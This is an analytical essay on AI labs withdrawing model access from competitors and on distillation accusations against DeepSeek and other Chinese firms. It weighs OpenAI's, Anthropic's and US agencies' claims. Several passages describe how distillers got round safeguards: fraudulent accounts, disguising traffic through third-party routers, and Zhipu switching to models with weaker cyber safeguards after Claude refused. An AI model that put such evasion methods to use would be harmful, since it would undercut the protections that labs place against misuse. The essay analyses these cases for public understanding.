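Windsurf made a code editor that let programmers choose among models from several labs, and Claude was a popular choice. In early May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models later that month, it did not give Windsurf direct access to them. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had also cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of the older Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. He wrote that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

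An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships" because it had limited computing capacity. Two days after Mohan's post, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan repeated at a TechCrunch event that the company was short of computing power and wanted to use it for lasting customers. He added, more directly, that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", but neither he nor the spokesperson mentioned safeguards.

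The shortage was probably real, but it explains only why Anthropic had to ration Claude. Anthropic gave Windsurf the lowest priority because of who was about to own it. Programmers could still use Claude in the editor by entering an API key they had bought from Anthropic, so Anthropic was not trying to keep Claude's outputs out of Windsurf's product. Anthropic also did not raise a suspicion of distillation, even though Windsurf had released its own coding models, called SWE-1, in May.

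Events soon provided a rough test of Anthropic's motive. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues in a deal worth about $2.4 billion that included a licence to Windsurf's technology. Less than six weeks after Kaplan's remark, Cognition, a start-up that makes a coding agent, bought the rest of the company and announced that the editor again had full access to the latest Claude models. As far as outsiders can tell, the safety of Windsurf's product had not changed, but OpenAI was no longer going to buy the company.

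Anthropic was open that it was simply declining to supply a competitor. But the episode showed that any business built on a lab's models could lose access to them without breaking a rule.

### Claude and the making of GPT-5

At the end of July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude's API. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*, which broke the story on 1 August, Anthropic told OpenAI that it had violated the terms of service. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ahead of GPT-5's launch. WIRED pointed to Anthropic's commercial terms, which ban building competing products.

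OpenAI described its conduct differently. According to The American Bazaar, its staff had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's models in coding, writing and safety. The safety tests compared the models' responses to prompts about self-harm and child sexual abuse. An OpenAI spokesperson called such comparisons "industry standard" and the cutoff "disappointing", and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

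These accounts describe two different activities. Writing software for GPT-5 with Claude Code would be using Claude to help build a competing product, while comparing the two models' test scores is measuring a competitor. Either would be distillation only if Claude's outputs became training data, which Anthropic did not allege. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) draws the same distinction with the phrase "Testing, not training".

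Anthropic also said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which is what OpenAI said it had been using Claude for. So either OpenAI's staff had been doing more than they admitted, as Nulty's remark about coding tools implies, or the cutoff changed less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic didn't explain to WIRED how the restriction would affect OpenAI's evaluation work.

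The fear that a rival would copy a model without its safeguards doesn't explain this cutoff well. OpenAI trained its models to refuse harmful requests, ran classifiers, and published evaluations of dangerous capabilities, much as Anthropic did. If good safeguards could earn any rival an exemption, OpenAI would have qualified. Anthropic continued to permit evaluations, which does show some concern for safety, because outside tests can reveal faults that a developer has missed. But permitting them would hardly reduce Anthropic's sales, and the permission also covered commercial benchmarking.

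The two labs' joint safety evaluation that summer further weakens the safety explanation. In June and early July each lab tested the other's publicly released models, and they published the results on 27 August. To make the tests informative, each gave the other API access with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic therefore gave OpenAI's safety researchers a less protected Claude only weeks before it revoked access for OpenAI's other staff. Anthropic would be unlikely to have done that if it thought OpenAI couldn't be trusted with dangerous capabilities. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the revocation had nothing to do with the joint work.

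Anthropic could have used some of the results to make a safety argument for the cutoff, but it did not cite them as a reason. It reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most respects, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including work on biological weapons. The tests bypassed some of the protections that customers would have encountered, so they are better evidence of the models' trained refusals than of OpenAI's safeguards as a whole.

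The cutoff cannot have affected GPT-5 much, because OpenAI released the model on 7 August, little more than a week later. Any lasting effect would have been to make OpenAI's engineers use their own coding tools, which a competitor in that market would presumably have wanted anyway.

### Cursor after SpaceX bought it

Cursor, a code editor made by the start-up Anysphere, also offered a choice of models. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere on 14 August. In June, Fortune (2026) had already quoted SpaceX as saying that its AI division had been training a model with Cursor for several months. Cursor was already offering that model, Grok 4.5, when OpenAI acted, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026).

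On 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It says that Twitter broke contracts after Musk bought it, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. In that testimony he said that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. OpenAI added that it had a "new level of accountability" for its coming model, Astra, and would not supply future models to Cursor.

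Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic and that he was talking to OpenAI about a solution. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, he wrote that Cursor had been one of OpenAI's first customers and had trusted its platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Musk said he "couldn't care less".

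OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of distillation, but it had an understandable reason to worry. When a programmer asks the editor to repair a function that fails a test, the model proposes a change, the programmer accepts or rejects it, and the test passes or fails. If the editor's owner stored all this, it would have a realistic prompt, a frontier model's answer, and a grade from someone who needed the code to work. A distiller with false accounts has to invent its prompts and avoid detection, whereas the editor's owner would receive such data through its normal business. Cursor offered arrangements under which model providers did not keep customers' data, but a contract about retention would help OpenAI only if it trusted the company that signed it.

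The planned cutoff would have stopped only part of this flow. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, programmers could still have connected their own OpenAI API keys for chat and agent requests, though not for autocomplete or background agents. OpenAI's answers would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned, but SpaceX would no longer have bought them in bulk. The volume would probably have fallen because users would have had to pay separately.

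The timing fits both safety and commercial motives. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner, so the purchase of Cursor largely determined when OpenAI had to decide. But the decision also came just before the release of Astra, which OpenAI placed at its highest level of cyber risk on 1 September. OpenAI withheld Astra at once and left older models in place for as long as the contract's notice period allowed. A lab would do this if its concern grew with a model's capabilities, but also if it wanted to keep its best new product for Codex, its own coding agent. The market research firm IDC took the commercial view in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), arguing that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive tool.

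A safety argument about copies without safeguards would have been more plausible against SpaceX than against OpenAI a year earlier. In January 2026, governments in several countries investigated or restricted Grok after users had it produce sexualised images of real people, a conspicuous failure of safeguards. OpenAI complained about broken contracts and gave accountability for Astra as an additional reason. It did not mention the Grok images or any other weakness in SpaceX's protections.

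OpenAI ultimately did not cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Programmers using the editor would get the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, and it credited technical progress by both teams (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Neither company published the protections or the financial terms.

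The reversal is consistent with OpenAI's original explanation. Stricter terms and technical controls could have addressed a worry that SpaceX would train on its outputs, but they could not have changed who owned the editor. OpenAI therefore evidently did not consider Musk's ownership an absolute bar, despite the history it had complained about in August. But money might also explain the change. Clubic relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. The details of the new protections would be the best evidence. The dispute was probably about distillation if SpaceX must let OpenAI audit what it stores and trains on, and probably not if the terms are much like the old ones at a better price.

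### Which competitors Anthropic supplies

Anthropic chose to go on supplying Cursor after SpaceX took over. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that Anthropic called Cursor a trusted partner and promised more computing capacity for Claude in the editor. Kaplan's remark about Windsurf might have suggested that Anthropic would stop, because Grok competes with Claude much as GPT does.

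Safety does not easily explain both decisions. In July 2025, a month after the Windsurf cutoff, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the leading labs on their safety practices and gave OpenAI a C and xAI a D. The grades are open to dispute, but few observers would have ranked xAI above OpenAI. Anthropic had therefore refused to supply Claude to a product that OpenAI, the more careful rival, was about to buy, but later kept supplying one that xAI had bought. By the time of the later decision, Musk had also admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, while Anthropic had not accused OpenAI of distillation.

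Commercial circumstances explain the difference better. Claude accounted for a large share of Cursor's usage, so leaving would have cost Anthropic a lot of income and given OpenAI and SpaceX a chance to take its place. By August 2026 Anthropic was also a major customer of the data centres of SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, reportedly paying $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's need to buy computing power partly supports what its spokesperson said in 2025, since a company short of computing power has to choose which customers to serve.

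## The accusations against DeepSeek

OpenAI has accused DeepSeek, an AI lab in Hangzhou, of unauthorized distillation since January 2025, first to reporters and then in writing to Congress. In September 2026, three American security agencies officially made the same accusation. DeepSeek has denied part of it. OpenAI's logs of the suspected requests and DeepSeek's training data could settle the dispute, but neither company has published them.

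### The first claims

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had said that training V3 cost only about $5.6 million. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store.

OpenAI then told reporters that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating too. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. But OpenAI gave no details when Fortune (2025) asked what its evidence was.

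OpenAI's complaint at this stage was about intellectual property and rivalry. Its spokesperson told Fortune that the company took countermeasures "to protect our IP" and wanted the government's help against "adversaries and competitors". The spokesperson did not mention the danger that a copy might lack safeguards. Microsoft evidently did not consider R1 too dangerous to distribute. It added the model to its Azure cloud catalogue on 29 January, while the reported investigation was under way, and said it had tested the model's safety first.

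The timing of OpenAI's complaint also suggests a competitive motive. If Microsoft's researchers saw the suspicious traffic in autumn, OpenAI had grounds to complain months before R1 came out, but it did so publicly only after R1 had become a serious rival. This is weak evidence, since companies seldom announce that they have closed an account and few reporters were asking about DeepSeek before January.

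Users had meanwhile noticed that V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Many took this as proof of distillation, but a model can also learn to do this from public web pages, which by 2024 contained a lot of text generated by ChatGPT.

In April 2025, OpenAI gave more detail in a statement quoted in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on China. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its models' protections to extract reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. The claim about extracting reasoning matters a great deal for R1, because OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have bought the full traces through the API.

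### DeepSeek's answer in Nature

DeepSeek replied to the accusations in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed paper published in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, and mainly in its supplement. The reply contains a denial and a method for producing reasoning without a teacher model.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, starting from V3-Base, which is V3 before any fine-tuning. It gave R1-Zero no worked solutions to imitate. For each question the model wrote a group of $G$ attempts, and on mathematics problems a program gave an attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer matched the known answer and 0 if it did not. Training then made each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

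$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If one of four attempts is right, it gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6. No other model's text enters the calculation, so R1-Zero cannot have copied OpenAI's reasoning at this stage. If all four attempts are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a starting model that is sometimes right.

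V3-Base was good enough for training to improve its answers. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, it already did better than GPT-4o on the reasoning problems. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the *Nature* paper, explained in the article that if the right answer is among the model's 15 most likely guesses, training can make it the most likely one.

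The origin of V3-Base's training data therefore matters. DeepSeek says that it used only ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, meaning text written by a model. It concedes that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers" and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It says that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the "cooldown", the last phase of training on general text. V3-Base may therefore have guessed well partly because its training data included ChatGPT's answers, though every lab that trained on the recent web was in the same position.

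Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek also told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement, DeepSeek says it collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions and had V3 and human annotators make them more readable. After a round of reinforcement learning on these, the improved model wrote about 600,000 reasoning examples for the final R1. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation.

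Even if all of this is true, an outside model could have contributed to R1 in other ways. Some of the 200,000 other examples came from V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek's earlier report on V3 said that its previous model, V2.5, wrote the non-reasoning answers in that data and people checked them, which leaves the question of how DeepSeek trained V2.5. The supplement also says that "an LLM" rewrote reasoning in a more conversational style, but it doesn't name the LLM. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it buys datasets from outside suppliers, and a supplier could have used ChatGPT to write them.

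DeepSeek's denial to the referees was also narrower than the accusation. DeepSeek could truthfully say that R1 never copied OpenAI's reasoning even if its staff had used GPT-4o to grade answers. In the supplement, DeepSeek names V3 as the judge for some of R1's reasoning data, which conflicts with OpenAI's April statement only if OpenAI was referring to the same grading.

The referees could not check most of this, because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* objects that DeepSeek's main text says only that the data came from the internet, and that even the long supplement omits where and how DeepSeek collected it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, another referee, told *Nature*'s news team that he could not be completely sure R1 had used no OpenAI examples, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the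 method suggested it worked well enough without them.

### OpenAI's memo to Congress

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House Select Committee a memo on what it called the "updated stakes" for American-led AI. OpenAI argued that DeepSeek was still distilling American models, now to train R1's successor.

The most direct claims appear in a Reuters report in The News. OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions. It said they hid where their requests came from by using third-party routers, which pass requests on to many labs' models. OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs from American models automatically for distillation.

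An outsider should judge these claims separately, because OpenAI was better placed to know some than others. It can see which accounts send requests and can often detect that a router has disguised them. Linking an account to a DeepSeek employee takes further evidence, such as payment details or an email address, and knowing that someone wrote the code for distillation takes still more. OpenAI might have learned the code's purpose because employees asked its models for help with it, but that is a guess. According to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026), the internal review behind the memo only "suggests" that DeepSeek staff circumvented the restrictions, which is more cautious than "we know".

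OpenAI cannot see DeepSeek's training runs, so it is inferring that the outputs were used to train a new model. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* quotes a cautious version of the claim, that Chinese developers and university labs used OpenAI's models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors. Anthropic reported later that month that DeepSeek had made about 150,000 exchanges with Claude, but this count is also evidence of access, not of training.

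OpenAI made both a commercial and a safety argument in the memo. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on capabilities that American labs had paid to develop. It also accused Chinese developers of "cutting corners" on safety and warned that safeguards are often lost when a rival copies a model. Both claims could be true, and outside tests have found weaknesses in DeepSeek's refusals. But the routers and automated code are not evidence about DeepSeek's safeguards, because a careful lab could have collected the same outputs in the same way.

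OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg on the memo, and DeepSeek did not respond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

Others soon repeated the accusations with more certainty than OpenAI had shown. The day after the memo, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property to Train its Own Models* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, described possible efforts to override ChatGPT's protections on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI had reportedly made a different and less sinister claim, that safeguards go missing from copies. In testimony for a House hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "in early 2025 to create its model R1". If DeepSeek did distil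 OpenAI's models for R1, it must have done nearly all of it in 2024. Mahmood added that DeepSeek had described using external data in a paper. By June, CNAS was writing that OpenAI and Anthropic had "documented" the activity, though the public documentation was largely the two companies' own statements.

### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the first government document to set out the accusations model by model. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's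 knowledge. They do not claim that Beijing ordered the campaigns.

On DeepSeek, the agencies list twelve American models and nine kinds of skill that the company allegedly distilled for R1 and V3, including legal work, agentic functions and writing with reasoning drafts. Their claims about the other five are similar:

| Company | When, according to the agencies | Alleged teachers | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
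| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 and many others | Kimi K2 and K3, especially software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2, especially reasoning and software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agentic functions in Step 4 |
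| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

Some of the conduct in the advisory is not distillation. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code for its own programming and tried to trick it into believing that it was a MiniMax product. That would breach Anthropic's terms on competing products. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but that model's open licence allows distillation.

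The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* emphasises how detailed these lists are, but the agencies give no number of accounts or requests for DeepSeek alone, and no DeepSeek outputs that match an American model's. The only source they cite for their account of DeepSeek is the company's own report on V3. They also describe warning signs of distillation, which Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises as round-the-clock use without human pauses, new subscriptions that reach their limits at once, and groups of accounts that act together. These signs help a lab to find a distiller but do not show how the agencies identified DeepSeek as one.

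The agencies may have excellent evidence that they cannot publish, because the NSA does not reveal how it intercepts foreign communications. Some of the skills on the list have odd names, such as "Coach/assistant capabilities" and "API rule-driven tasks", which could come from a company's internal files. The names could equally have come from OpenAI, Anthropic and the other labs, in which case the advisory would repeat the labs' accusations more than confirm them.

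The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. That does not follow, because a lab could send millions of requests and still have developed most of its model's ability itself. By DeepSeek's figures, R1's roughly 800,000 supervised examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. "Billions of tokens" from a frontier model could therefore supply a large part of a fine-tuning set like R1's, but only a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3-Base.

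The same figures help assess the agencies' accusation that the $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it omits the price of distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its V3 report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, so nobody should have read it as the full cost of the model. At o1's list price in early 2025, $60 per million output tokens, 4.3 billion tokens would have cost about $260,000. Even if DeepSeek had thrown away four answers for every one it kept, the bill would have been about $1.3 million. If DeepSeek did distil, OpenAI's spending on developing the teacher model is a larger omission from the figure than the price of the data.

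The agencies also put competition ahead of safety. In their summary, they warn of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership" and complain that the companies save time and money. They also say the companies "evade safeguards", but they mean the American labs' protections, not protections missing from the copies. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged the labs to act against campaigns "that threaten to close the gap" with American companies. In the same press release, quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, he connected the secure use of AI with America's "global competitiveness". A rival's progress can be a security problem in itself for a government, but that argument is about who owns the model, not about unguarded copies.

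### Dates that do not fit

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled the twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. This cannot be right as written, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. At least eight of the twelve models came out after the original R1, so they cannot have helped to train it.

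DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, which explains part of the list. The table pairs each American model with the first DeepSeek release it could realistically have influenced.

| DeepSeek release | Date | Models on the agencies' list that could first have helped |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7, with only a month to spare |
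| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 |
| V3.1-Terminus | September 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The two remaining models on the list are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI sold no models under those exact names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.

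Evidence from outside the government best supports the accusation about the May version of R1. Soon after its release, some developers said it seemed to have learned from Gemini, as FDD mentions, and one of them pointed to its preference for the same words and expressions. Similar wording is suggestive, but two models can also write alike because they trained on similar text.

Later versions of the models could explain only part of the claim. DeepSeek released no new R1 after May 2025, so GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot have been used to train any published model called R1. They could have been used for later versions of V3, but DeepSeek would then have had to collect the outputs after mid-2025. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, in which the agencies used "R1 and V3" for everything DeepSeek built and gave an end date several months too early. DeepSeek may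 also have trained models it never released.

The agencies make similar slips elsewhere. They say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so only an update to M2 could have benefited. Their list for Moonshot includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same model.

These mistakes make the advisory harder to trust on points that nobody outside the agencies can check, though they do not show that DeepSeek is innocent. The advisory gets some facts wrong that anyone could have looked up. The mistakes also make it useless as evidence about the R1 of January 2025, because it does not separate what DeepSeek allegedly took before that release from what it allegedly took later.

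### How strong is the case?

DeepSeek has admitted that V3-Base was trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of something else, and labs everywhere collect such pages.

It is plausible, and in my judgement likely, that DeepSeek staff also collected outputs directly and trained on some of them.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the agencies have all reported signs of distillation by DeepSeek, the data would have been cheap, and the practice seems common. The agencies say DeepSeek's targets included xAI's Grok, though Musk has admitted that xAI itself trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models*. The number of accusers is weaker evidence than it might seem, because three of them sell models that compete with DeepSeek's or have a stake in a company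 that does, and the agencies may have relied on the labs' information.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that attracted the most attention in January 2025, that R1 got its reasoning ability from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has published a method that produces reasoning without a teacher model, and other researchers have used it successfully. OpenAI could still be right that DeepSeek extracted reasoning from its models, but the public cannot tell how much DeepSeek took or whether any of it was used to train R1.

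OpenAI may not know the amount either. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in written testimony in April 2026 that the labs' efforts to detect and prevent misuse had met with "mixed success" (Toner, 2026).

OpenAI could strengthen its case without revealing how it detects distillers. It could let an independent auditor examine the suspected accounts, confirm the link to DeepSeek, and check whether DeepSeek's models reproduce unusual passages from the logged answers. DeepSeek could also let an auditor search its fine-tuning data for those passages.

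## The extraction campaigns against Claude disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has published many more figures about distillation than OpenAI has. It made three disclosures in 2026: a blog post on 23 February, a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, and part of a report on the misuse of Claude, released on 10 September, two days after the American agencies' advisory. All the companies it accused are Chinese, so Anthropic's refusal to serve China already barred them from using Claude, whatever they did with its answers.

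### What Anthropic counted

The figures below are Anthropic's own. Anthropic published the first set, and the June figures come from Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters story about the letter. The rest are from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Disclosed | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
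|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the three companies together |
| February | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | (as above) |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
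| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| September | SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Not given |
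| September | MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The two Alibaba rows overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice, but they allow a rough comparison over time. The June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if the September count includes all of those exchanges, about 122 million remain for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use of Claude after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found traffic that it had missed in June. Anthropic hasn't said which. It says that when it banned the first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, and that the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

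DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges in February, but during its two-week campaign in July it averaged more than 860,000 a day, over three times Moonshot's daily average for May to July.

Like DeepSeek's February count, these numbers measure only access. Anthropic does not define "exchange", but it presumably means one request and its answer. A coding agent sends a new request at nearly every step, so one programming task can produce dozens of exchanges. Some of the traffic was also unrelated to training data, as when Moonshot used Claude to answer its own customers.

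### What the companies were after

The companies mostly sought ordinary commercial skills. Moonshot wanted coding, data analysis, computer vision and agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps. MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Alibaba wanted software engineering, long tasks and, above all, the reasoning traces behind Claude's answers. Anthropic says Alibaba used these traces to train three generations of its Qwen models.

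Several companies also used Claude to prepare or grade training data. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Xiaomi had Claude clean up people's conversations with its MiMo models and grade some of the answers.

Alibaba used Claude for research on model architecture, and SenseTime had it write data-processing software and monitor training runs, none of which is distillation. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from using Claude this way, but hiding Claude's reasoning would do little to prevent it.

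Only one of the campaigns that Anthropic describes, Zhipu's, sought plainly dangerous knowledge, which concerned cyberattacks. Anthropic does not say how many of Zhipu's exchanges were about cyberattacks. But all of Zhipu's traffic made up less than 2% of the roughly 190 million exchanges counted in the September report, and Zhipu used most of it to clean up reasoning traces. Anthropic mentions no company that tried to extract knowledge of biological weapons. It calls the targets Claude's "most differentiated capabilities" in February and some of its "most valuable capabilities" in September, which is how a company would describe its competitive advantage.

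Anthropic replies with OpenAI's argument that skills carry over from harmless outputs, but says it has tested the claim. It reports that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the training exchanges contained little about either. It also reports significant gains in coding, agentic work and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. If so, a campaign about software engineering could be dangerous too. But Anthropic does not describe the experiments in the report. It doesn't say which models it used, how large the gain was, or whether a student trained on freely available data would have gained as much. Without that last comparison, readers can't tell how much of the danger came from Claude.

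### Zhipu's attempt on cyber skills

Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Anthropic says that in June Zhipu spent ten days collecting reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and then had Claude clean them for use in training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through the cleaning software. Zhipu also had Claude write tasks with solutions and tests, and score and filter training data.

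The cyber campaign came later, shortly before Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Zhipu's researchers turned public datasets of known software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find and exploit a flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. They then needed a capable model to solve the challenges so that they could train on its solutions.

Zhipu's employees first tried Fable, the most capable Claude model open to the public. Fable has stronger cyber safeguards than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic says these spoiled Zhipu's attempts until it gave up. Zhipu then turned to the top model of another American lab, which Anthropic does not name, and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, which it used mainly to grade the other model's solutions. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these two models expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker.

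The case shows that a safeguard against misuse can also hinder distillation. If Fable refuses to solve a hacking challenge, the distiller gets no solution to train on. Anthropic doesn't have to work out who is asking, because the safeguard can block criminals, students and distillers alike. This is an advantage over closing accounts, which works only after Anthropic has recognised the distiller. The case also supports the objection that a teacher model that refuses dangerous requests can pass on little dangerous skill, at least when the distiller wants that skill directly.

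But Zhipu still found another model to distill from. Fable's safeguards delayed it, perhaps only for the time needed to change models, and the skill was only as well protected as the least guarded model able to teach it. One lab cannot fix this alone, though Anthropic could have put stricter safeguards on Opus 4.6. Those safeguards would also have hindered security teams and students, who solve the same kind of challenge for honest reasons. Anthropic admits a similar difficulty in the report's biology cases, where it concludes that a classifier cannot reliably tell a user's intent in highly technical work. It therefore wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has verified.

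In August, Zhipu said that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). If Zhipu's claim is right, it built a strong cyber model despite its failure with Fable. Anthropic has not shown how much the distilled solutions contributed, so Zhipu may also have needed little help from American models.

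Anthropic is the only source for what happened with Fable, and its account makes its newest product look good. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned why Zhipu's employees switched. They may have discussed their plans in requests to Claude, but that is a guess. The account is somewhat more credible because Anthropic also admits that Zhipu found one of its own models easier to use, which it would probably have left out if it only wanted to promote its product.

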